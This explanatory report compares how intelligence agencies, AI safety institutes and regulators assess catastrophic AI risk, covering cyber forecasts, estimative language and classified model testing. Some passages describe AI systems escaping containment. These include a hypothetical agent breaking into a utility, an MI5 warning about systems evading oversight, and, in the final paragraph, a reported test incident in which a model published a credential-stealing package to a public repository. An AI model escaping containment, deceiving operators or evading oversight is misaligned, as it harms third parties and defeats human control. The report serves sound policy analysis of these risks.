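# Intelligence agencies and AI safety institutes in the assessment of catastrophic AI risk

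## What are intelligence agencies, AI safety institutes and regulators each for?

Governments can ask three kinds of public body whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Intelligence agencies collect and analyse information, much of it secret, about threats to national security. AI safety institutes, which have existed only since November 2023, test advanced AI models and research their risks. Regulators are civilian bodies with legal power to demand information from companies or to penalise them. None can answer the question alone, because some of the evidence is in the communications of hostile governments, some emerges only when a model is tested, and much never leaves the company that built the model.

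The division of work between these bodies became a political issue in the US in 2026. That year the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A civilian institute had been doing that kind of testing.

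### Catastrophe and its two routes

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, distinguishes "catastrophic" from "existential" events, terms often used interchangeably, by how well states could respond. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response, at first exceeds or defeats the state's efforts to manage it, and destroys lives or economic vitality on a large scale. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. A biological attack or a nationwide financial meltdown could be a catastrophe under this definition, which is practical because people can use it without taking a view on extinction.

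Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the causes into malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue AIs" that escape human control. Malicious use and loss of control cause harm directly, while races and careless organisations mostly make those two more likely. A company in a hurry may let thieves copy its model, for example, or may release one that it does not understand. This division does not fit every case. CNAS also worries that AI in nuclear command systems could accidentally set off a nuclear exchange, which might involve neither a malicious user nor a system outside human control.

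In the malicious-use route, people use AI to cause mass harm by biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber means. The risk depends on uplift, the extra ability that a model gives a person compared with the tools they already have. Hendrycks and colleagues begin with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world and killed 13 people in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The fear is that a similar group could now get expert help from AI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argue that AI assistants could multiply the number who have the skills by orders of magnitude. The number would grow much less if other people are held back by a lack of laboratory practice or materials rather than a lack of knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment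 in which researchers changed a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, though turning a candidate molecule into a weapon would take much more work.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. In 2023 mainly theorists discussed this risk. By November 2026 Britain's safety institute had written to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that although it remained highly uncertain, it believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

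### Intelligence agencies

Large states usually divide intelligence work by place and method. Foreign collection agencies, such as the American CIA and Britain's MI6, recruit human sources abroad and gather other governments' secrets. Security services, such as Britain's MI5, work mainly against threats inside their own country. In the United States, the FBI does this work alongside ordinary federal policing. Signals intelligence agencies, such as the American NSA and Britain's GCHQ, intercept and decode foreign communications.

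Both signals agencies also do defensive work, which is important for AI because it involves dealing with companies and the public. GCHQ does this work through the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and the NSA publishes its own advisories. In December 2026 the NSA urged agencies with national security systems to upgrade their encryption, citing discoveries by frontier AI companies and progress in quantum computing, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

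Someone then has to combine these findings. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and the joint assessments that reach the president. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October 2026 President Trump also made the Director, Jay Clayton, his AI czar. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee agrees a common assessment for ministers.

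Intelligence agencies work in a loop called the intelligence cycle. Ministers or officials set a question, and collectors look for relevant material. Specialists decrypt, translate and sort what comes in. Analysts weigh it and write a threat assessment, a judgement about who could and would cause harm, by what means and how soon. The assessment goes to the people who asked, and their next questions start the loop again. If no minister asks about a danger, collectors have little reason to look for it, and ministers can easily fail to ask about a danger that has no foreign government or terrorist group behind it.

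### Safety institutes

When the British government founded the first AI safety institute, most testing of the most capable models took place inside the companies that made them, and outsiders could not verify the results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives this as one reason for founding the institute. Another is that only governments can run tests on national security matters, because these tests require very sensitive knowledge. The institute opened on 2 November 2023 and made an existing taskforce permanent, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States set up its own institute the same month within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, and Singapore also founded one.

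The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* connects these foundings to the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well, but by the time those effects are clear, the technology is too entrenched to change easily. A body that tests models is one way to learn about their effects earlier.

The British institute's stated mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI, which is close to what a minister might ask of an intelligence agency, but its method is quite different. An institute runs capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. It needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), testers can download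 them without that cooperation. The UK government wrote in 2023 that the institute was not a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions and would not declare any system "safe". Three years later, cooperation was still voluntary. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's expertise.

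Both institutes changed their names in 2025. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, told the chair of a Commons committee that "AI Security Institute" better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The British institute gained a criminal misuse team, in partnership with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. eWeek quoted Kyle as promising that the institute's work would not change, and a press release as ruling out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because the 2023 plan included a strand of testing for societal impacts, including biased outputs. Loss of control remained a concern after the change. A ministerial statement of 24 February 2025,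 reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), repeated a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. In July 2026 the government moved the institute (UK AISI) into the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

The American change was more political. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations, examine foreign models for back doors, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that did not include loss of control.

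CAISI changed its name again after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its published list of tasks is nearly the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so this report uses CAISI for both periods. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, put CAISI's funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's.

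### Regulators

A regulator can give companies orders, and a company that refuses its legal demand for documents can be fined. By contrast, a company can turn down a safety institute's request for access, and the law tightly limits what intelligence agencies may collect domestically (the FBI, which can obtain warrants, is a partial exception).

Regulators mostly lack a remit that covers catastrophe. Britain has spread AI oversight across bodies set up for other purposes. The Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* names four that coordinate their work: the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, which covers personal data, and Ofcom, which covers communications. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, is closer to a regulator of frontier models, the most capable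 general-purpose models at a given time.

| | Intelligence agency | Safety institute | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Warn of threats from states, groups and individuals | Find out what models can do and whether safeguards work | Make companies obey the law |
| Legal power | Secret collection, mostly abroad | Little; relies on agreements | Can demand information and impose penalties |
| Sources | Agents, intercepts, allies, public material | Hands-on tests, talks with developers | Company records, inspections, complaints |
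| Audience | Ministers, officials, armed forces | Governments, developers, researchers | Companies, courts, the public |
| Publication | Seldom, and with secrets removed | Often, though not in full | Rules and penalties usually public |

### Sabotage of a power grid

Suppose a government wants to assess the risk of someone using an AI model to black out part of the country. Attackers did this without AI in Ukraine in December 2015. They broke into the office networks of three electricity distributors, reached the control systems from there and opened the breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. To judge how much AI adds to this risk, the government needs to answer four questions.

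Safety institutes investigate whether a model can do something dangerous, and UK AISI published a partial answer in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. It gave models from the American developer OpenAI a machine with network access but no login credentials for the Windows domains, and told them to take administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

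The test has large caveats. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a research company, not a utility, so the test is evidence about the office-network half of an attack like the Ukrainian one but not the control-room half. UK AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is the central question for "AI-assisted" sabotage. In 2024, CNAS judged that the systems then available did not obviously alter catastrophic risk to a significant degree in any one domain. Even with these caveats, that judgement no longer looks reliable for cyber.

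Intelligence agencies have the job of finding out who would want to black out a country, because testing a model cannot show this. The work takes agents, intercepts and investigation. Foreign intelligence agencies cover hostile states, while security services cover extremists or insiders at home. Even after an attack, it may be unclear who was responsible. When Burnham disclosed in November 2026 that AI tools had helped in a cyber-attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the authorities had not yet determined who was behind it.

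Evidence on whether the attackers could get the model is spread across several organisations. The developer knows its customers and its own security. Counter-intelligence officers, whose job is to detect foreign spying and theft, may know whether another state is trying to steal the weights. A regulator with the right remit could compel the company to show how it guards them. A safety institute can estimate how soon open-weight models will match the closed one, so that attackers no longer need to steal it. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the current gap holds, restricting access to a dangerous closed model delays attackers' access to similar capabilities by about half a year.

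Whether defences would hold depends on the grid, which its operators know best. Energy regulators such as Ofgem in Great Britain can inspect the operators and penalise lapses. The NCSC can say what attackers are now able to do. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. The NCSC has nonetheless told Britain to be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years.

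A firm "no" to any of the four questions would greatly reduce the danger, which is a reason to ask them separately. But the answers affect one another. Analysts who assume that only a state could attack a power grid will watch states. If a model can do the office-network half of the attack for a few hundred dollars, those analysts may be watching too few suspects, and they will learn this from the testers before they learn it from intercepted communications.

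### The same questions without a saboteur

While working on a difficult task in a developer's test environment, an AI agent (a model that carries out actions by itself) might find a way out and break into a utility's network without anyone telling it to. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST's CAISI, the NSA and CISA (the US civilian cyber-defence agency), calls this a "control incident". The term covers significant actions that breach the limits an operator has set and are "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any adversary directed them.

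Safety institutes are still responsible for the question about capability. Zero Energy fits this case better than it fits sabotage, because the models in it worked without human help.

The question about intent concerns a model, so there is nobody to recruit as a source and no conspiracy to overhear. The nearest substitute is to ask what the model tends to do when a rule blocks its goal. The evidence is in test results, activity logs and training records, nearly all of which the developer holds. In its 2023 plan, the UK government already assigned its institute to study such tendencies, including deceiving operators, self-replicating and adapting to human attempts to intervene. Intelligence agencies keep the narrower task of finding out whether a foreign service is involved. In the first hours of an incident, an agent misbehaving on its own may look just like one that a foreign service has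 hijacked, and the American definition depends on ruling out a hijacking.

When the threat is the model itself, assessors have to ask whether it could escape, rather than whether someone could obtain it. The answer depends on the developer's containment. An AI safety institute can test that containment if the developer gives it access, and a regulator can demand the records if it has the legal power to do so.

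The utility's own defences would work in much the same way against either intruder, but people must also be able to notice the agent and shut it down. UK AISI told Burnham in its letter that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Under the American guidance, developers should monitor their agents, stop unwanted activity, strengthen containment before starting again, and notify the government. All of that is voluntary, so if a developer ignores it, officials may hear of an incident only when the damage appears on somebody else's network.

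## What have intelligence agencies said in public about catastrophic AI risk?

Intelligence agencies have published a lot about AI and cyber-attacks but little about other ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Four texts from 2025 and 2026 matter most here. The earliest is the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a set of graded forecasts from May 2025. That October Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, discussed AI systems that might escape human control in his annual speech on threats to Britain. The House of Lords Library reproduces the passage in a briefing for a parliamentary debate. In March the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its *Annual Threat Assessment*, which combines the work of all the American agencies. In June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) issued a joint warning to business leaders. The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance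 of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

| Text | Main prediction about AI | Period | Stated probability | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, May 2025 | More frequent and more intense cyber intrusions | To 2027 | Graded, from "remote chance" to "almost certainly" | Classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic and open sources |
| MI5 speech, October 2025 | Some AI systems may evade human control | "The years ahead" | None | The continuing growth of AI capabilities |
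| U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 | Growing impact on every industry; a Chinese bid for leadership by 2030 | Mainly one year, but "the coming years" for AI | None in the passage on AI | The agencies' collective insights |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June 2026 | Models that exceed industry expectations and transform cyber attack and defence | Months | None | None |

None of the four includes a probability that AI will cause mass deaths. Only the NCSC says how likely its forecasts about AI are, and readers can easily misjudge them if they don't know what British analysts mean by words such as "unlikely".

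### What "likely" means

In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from about 20 to 80%.

To prevent this, agencies now use estimative language, a fixed list of words that each stand for a range of probabilities. British analysts take theirs from the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official who sets standards for the profession. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203.

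| British term | Range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
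| Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who thinks the odds are 22% has to choose the range above or below. Analysts in both countries also distinguish probability from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. They might call an event unlikely with low confidence, meaning that the evidence is weak and one new report could change the estimate a lot. None of the four texts gives a confidence level for its claims about AI.

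The NCSC judged in May 2025 that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to be developed between then and 2027, and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of between one in four and about one in three. That is less reassuring than the word sounds in ordinary English, and high enough that the operator of a power grid ought to plan for such attacks.

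### Cyber-attacks

The NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods of attack more than it would create new ones. It judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to study their victims, look for software flaws, write basic malware and sort through stolen data. It expected that the most significant development would highly likely be the use of AI to find and exploit software flaws. After a software company announces a flaw and issues a fix, attackers try to exploit the flaw before customers install the fix. By 2025 they needed only days to do this, and the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly shorten the time further. This leaves organisations that install fixes slowly exposed, including many operators of industrial control systems, which run physical machinery.

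The NCSC was less sure about critical systems. It saw a realistic possibility that they would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming defences lagged behind or stayed as they were. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by then, so it thought a divide between protected and exposed systems was almost certain. It expected that only highly capable states would be able to exploit AI fully in advanced operations in the near term, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models.

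These forecasts updated a January 2024 assessment, in which the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years. The 2025 assessment included a caveat about its own forecasts, that "technical surprise is likely". The Zero Energy test of December 2026, in which models took over a simulated company network without human help, may be such a surprise. It does not refute the "unlikely" judgement, because no defenders were monitoring the network and it was not a real attack, but an analyst assessing the same question today would have to take it into account.

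A year later, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote very differently. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform cyber attack and defence, and added: "The timeline is not years, it is months." It is unclear what that timeline refers to. Read with the sentence before it, it is a forecast of how soon AI will transform hacking. Australia's signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, used the phrase for a more modest claim in its *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. The joint text supports both readings, because the narrower claim appears near its end. An executive deciding how much to spend this year would want to know which one the agencies meant.

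The joint warning also contains no yardstick terms and cites no intelligence, test or incident. Readers have to trust its six signatories, who have unusual access. Five run cyber security for signals intelligence agencies, including the NSA and GCHQ, and the sixth was the acting director of CISA, the civilian American agency. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, 2026) bases the warning on frontier AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale.

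The agencies advised exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching faster, replacing unsupported equipment, restricting access and rehearsing for a breach. They conceded that none of this was new, which fits the NCSC's view that AI mostly speeds up attacks that defenders already know. The worst outcome they described was a major operational and financial crisis for an organisation, well short of CNAS's definition of a catastrophe. The NCSC later came closer to describing one when it advised Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years.

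The U.S. Intelligence Community's written assessment says less about AI and hacking than Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, did when she presented it to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. Its cyber chapter covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware gangs without mentioning AI, and its AI chapter notes only the technology's potential to influence cyber operations. In her prepared statement, Gabbard (2026) said that AI would "likely accelerate" cyber threats. If she was using the official scale, "likely" means a probability of 55–80%, but neither her statement nor the published assessment includes a key to such terms.

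Her example was an extortion operation in August 2025 in which attackers used an AI tool against government bodies, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called the operation "China-run", but the prepared statement does not name a country. Although the case is good evidence that criminals use AI, it is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because extortionists want their victims to survive and pay.

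### Foreign competition

The American assessment devotes about one of its 34 pages to AI, roughly as much as it devotes to the Arctic, and most of that page is about who leads. The U.S. Intelligence Community calls China the most capable competitor and writes that it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. The agencies do not say how likely China is to succeed. They list its advantages as talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships, and note that only a few regions can make the most advanced chips. Elsewhere in the document, the analysts indicate how likely their claims are to be true (al-Qaeda "probably" has between 15,000 and 28,000 members), but they use no such words in the pages on AI.

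In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that China-based companies were running industrial-scale "distillation" campaigns against American developers, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, which lets a company copy some of that model's abilities without repeating all the work.

Whether any of this concerns catastrophic risk depends on one's view of the race between states to lead in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues count that race as a cause of catastrophe because it pushes everyone to take shortcuts. The American agencies treat falling behind as the danger. They call leadership in AI a "first-mover advantage" and do not discuss whether the race makes accidents or misuse more likely.

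### Weapons

Most writing on AI misuse centres on biological weapons, but the agencies' public texts hardly connect AI to them. The U.S. Intelligence Community devotes more than two pages to weapons of mass destruction. It warns that advances in bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genome editing could lead to novel biological threats or an accidental release, but does not include AI among them. The chapter on AI mentions its potential to aid "weapons and systems design" without specifying which weapons.

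Earlier editions were a little more specific. Defense One compared three years of assessments and found that the 2024 edition had raised the possibility of AI helping to develop new chemical weapons. AI became far more prominent in the assessments between 2024 and 2026, so the thinner treatment of chemical weapons does not reflect a general loss of interest in AI.

The British and Five Eyes texts do not fill the gap. The NCSC limited its assessment to cyber intrusion, and the joint warning covers only cyber security. McCallum discussed terrorists in his October speech, but the uses of AI he attributed to them were propaganda and target reconnaissance, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. He said that hostile states used it to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyber-attacks.

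### Loss of control

McCallum was the most direct of the intelligence chiefs about AI that acts on its own. After describing current threats, he said MI5 also needed to examine the possible future danger of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He called himself a tech optimist on the whole and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". He said AI might never "mean" harm, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. He expected MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking about what defending the country might require in the years ahead.

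This is a very thin forecast, since the head of MI5 gave no date, no probability and no evidence beyond the growth of AI capabilities. It is interesting because a security service normally investigates people, and he was telling the public that MI5 might one day have to defend the country against something that is neither a person nor a person's tool. Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted the sentence in a question to the government, which the House of Lords scheduled for debate on 8 January 2026.

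According to the House of Lords Library briefing for that debate, experts agreed at the time that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant risk. That may explain McCallum's caution. The briefing also distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In passive loss, people stop overseeing a system properly, perhaps because its decisions are too fast or too opaque, or because they trust it too much. In active loss, which McCallum's word "evade" suggests, the system itself undermines their control.

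The American assessment leans towards the passive kind. The U.S. Intelligence Community gives the subject two sentences. In one, it says it is "essential" for humans to keep control of the machines and of how people use AI, which is advice that intelligence analysts usually leave to policymakers. In the other, which follows a list of military and intelligence uses such as choosing targets and steering uncrewed vehicles, it calls for careful engineering to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before AI is widely deployed for these uses. Both sentences fit a worry about armed forces handing over too much to software.

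Gabbard used stronger wording, telling the senators that humans must remain in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people", which sounds more like active loss. The next day, at another hearing on the same assessment, Gabbard (2026) told a House committee in *Opening Statement As Delivered* that she was presenting the agencies' assessments and not her personal opinions, which suggests that the line was not just her own view. She did not explain how such a violation might happen or how likely the agencies thought it was. UK AISI, a safety institute, has since given Britain a blunter official warning in its letter to Burnham.

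Intelligence agencies have published whole documents on cyber-attacks. They have given foreign competition most of a page and a separate advisory, and loss of control a few sentences and part of a speech. They have said the least in public about the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

### Why public silence proves little

The agencies may consider AI-assisted bioweapons important, and may be studying them, without saying so in public. An agency that discovered a hostile state using AI to design a pathogen would have good reasons to keep quiet. Publishing the discovery would alert that state that someone had seen its work, and might lead it to the source. A detailed account could also help others copy the method. The U.S. Intelligence Community says its analysts can give policymakers more information "in a classified setting".

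A document's purpose also determines what it leaves out. The annual assessment, which American law requires, concentrates on the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the following year, so a danger that most experts place five or ten years away is unlikely to get a long entry. The NCSC publishes for businesses and public bodies that need to protect their networks, and these readers can do nothing about a pathogen.

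Politics may also affect what the agencies say in public. Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI's role in election interference or disinformation in the 2026 assessment or at the Senate hearing, though intelligence chiefs had discussed both at length in 2024. Since then, the Trump administration and the Republican party had dismantled American efforts against misinformation. Defense One does not prove that this led to the omission. But European officials were still warning about the same threat that week, so its absence from the American assessment is poor evidence that it had gone away.

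Outsiders cannot tell from the agencies' silence whether they have done secret work on AI and pathogens. McCallum told his audience "We're on the case", which could describe the work of a large team or of a few people. Outsiders can check only what the agencies publish, and they may be unable to see the evidence behind it. For example, the NCSC combines classified intelligence with open sources and does not show which judgements depend on which kind of source.

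### What practitioners say

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and specialists about subjects that agencies avoid in public. They answered confidentially between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, by 2050. A third expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain that control.

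The contrast with the official texts is especially sharp on biological weapons. Of the respondents, 33% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing such a weapon, and another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years. Only 12% thought it unlikely ever to do so. Some of those who wrote longer answers objected that making and spreading a pathogen remains the bottleneck, however good AI becomes at designing one. When the institute asked whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI in cyberspace, nobody was highly confident that they could, and 48% said it would depend entirely on how the system had been built and deployed.

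These figures are weak evidence of what intelligence agencies think. Only 21% of the respondents had worked in the intelligence community, or about 23 people if everyone answered that question. More had experience in the Department of Defense (47%) or the State Department (36%). The sample also leans heavily towards people already interested in the subject, since 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. They may be better informed than their colleagues, or they may have chosen the field because it worried them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in building the most powerful AI, partnered with and supported the project. Its involvement could have affected who agreed to take part. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The answers are also individuals' private guesses, which have not been checked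 and debated as an agency's judgement would be.

Even if an agency agreed with the more worried respondents, the public might not notice. British analysts call a chance of up to about 5% "remote", a word that would alarm few readers. Yet a 5% chance of at least 10 million deaths means an expected toll of at least 500,000. Spread evenly over the years to 2050, a 5% chance is about 0.2% a year, which an assessment that looks mainly one year ahead could easily leave out.

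## What does classified knowledge add to the testing of an AI model?

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether its o1 model could help someone build a nuclear weapon and concluded that it could not meaningfully help, at least with its safeguards on. But OpenAI had used no classified information, which limited its ability to assess certain steps in developing a weapon. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the US Department of Energy. Governments that keep classified knowledge out of their public reports can still use it to test models. In a classified evaluation, they use secret test material, secret systems or staff with security clearances.

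### What secrets are good for

Building a weapon of mass destruction takes many steps, but only a few account for most of the difficulty. People who have run or studied weapons programmes know which ones. Testers who lack that knowledge tend to ask about what is in the textbooks, which may cover only steps that have never stopped anyone. OpenAI gave its models 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear topics such as detection, reactor physics and enrichment, and another 87 that required expert and tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up by doing the work. OpenAI found that o1, with its safeguards on, beat the older GPT-4o by 20% on the larger set. This is good evidence that o1 knew more about nuclear engineering, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that o1 could help a bomb-maker through the steps where others had got stuck.

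Classified knowledge also covers what real adversaries can already do. A model that explains a technique gives nothing new to a government that mastered it decades ago, but may give a great deal to a small group that keeps failing at it. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo attack, tried to make biological weapons and failed, and outsiders learned most of what they know about that failure after police arrested its members. Intelligence agencies try to learn about such failures earlier. If they find out that a group has money and a laboratory but is stuck on one step, testers can check whether a model solves that step. If the intelligence is wrong or out of date, as it may be, the testers will be checking a problem the group doesn't have.

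The weakest argument for classified tests is that they help with "contamination", a problem that affects every test of a language model. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and if that text includes a test and its answers, a model can score well from memory. Developers know about this problem, and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has a section on "decontamination" in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6. A question that has only ever existed on classified computers cannot have leaked into training data, provided the secrecy has held. But anyone can write new questions and keep them off the internet, so only questions whose answers are secret need to be classified.

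Intelligence agencies also have computer networks that outsiders aren't allowed to access. A simulated network such as Zero Energy contains the weaknesses its designers thought of and a few accidental ones, like the misconfigured router, while a real network has old software, rushed changes and forgotten accounts. A government that wants to know whether a model could get into its secret systems will learn most by testing the model on those systems or on close copies.

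### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 80 of 100 public questions about a weapon. Testers use these questions as a proxy because they cannot ask about the steps that matter most. The score looks alarming, but when cleared experts give the model the three steps they know to be decisive, it solves only one.

How much danger this adds depends on who has the model. Suppose a group of beginners must get through three steps and has a one-in-five chance at each unaided, and the model raises that chance to nine in ten at any step it can solve. Without the model, they succeed 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). With a model that can solve one step, they succeed 3.6% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2), which is 4.5 times as often, but they will still almost certainly fail. A better-funded programme might have already mastered two steps and be stuck on the third.

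| Chance of success | No model | Model solves one step | Model solves all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 0.8% | 3.6% | 73% |
| Programme stuck on one step | 20% | 90% if it is that step, otherwise 20% | 90% |

The secret test is therefore reassuring about the beginners, but it could be reassuring or alarming about the better-funded programme, depending on where that programme is stuck. Officials need intelligence agencies to find that out.

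A public test can also understate the danger. Another model might answer only 40 of the 100 public questions, because it is weak on the history and terminology they cover, yet solve all three decisive steps. Officials who saw only the public score might approve the model, although it would raise the beginners' chances from under 1% to 73%. Testers can also underestimate the danger by leaving a model's safeguards on, because it may then refuse questions it could answer.

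This assumes the experts have picked the right three steps. Much of what they know comes from programmes that states ran, often decades ago. A model might find a way around a step that held everyone up in the past, or a small group might get stuck on a step that gave a state no trouble. Three tasks are also a very small test, so the testers would want to try several versions of each before they trusted the result.

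### How a classified evaluation works

Outside testers need a developer's agreement to access an unreleased model. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements with the institute's successor, CAISI, in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the new agreements allow tests before and after release and support testing in classified environments. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations were classified.

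The developer then gives CAISI the model, often with safeguards reduced or removed, because a commercial version would refuse many of the questions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave government testers a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Some were "helpful-only" models, which comply with requests that the public version would refuse. Testers can use an unprotected version to measure what the model can do and a protected one to see how much of that the safeguards block.

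Running the model is difficult because the government and the company both have secrets to protect. If testers type secret questions into a model on the company's ordinary servers, the company's logs will contain those secrets. Copying the weights onto a government computer avoids this, but the company then has to trust the government with its most valuable property. One solution is to load the weights onto a machine that the government has approved for secret material and cut off from the internet. CAISI has also looked for methods that expose less information. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March it partnered with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

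Isolating the machine also protects everyone else. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes incidents in which test environments were not properly sealed. In one, the model Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library of Python code, apparently treating this as part of a simulation. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, where the code stole credentials and used them to get further in. An agent that escaped a classified test this way could take secret material with it.

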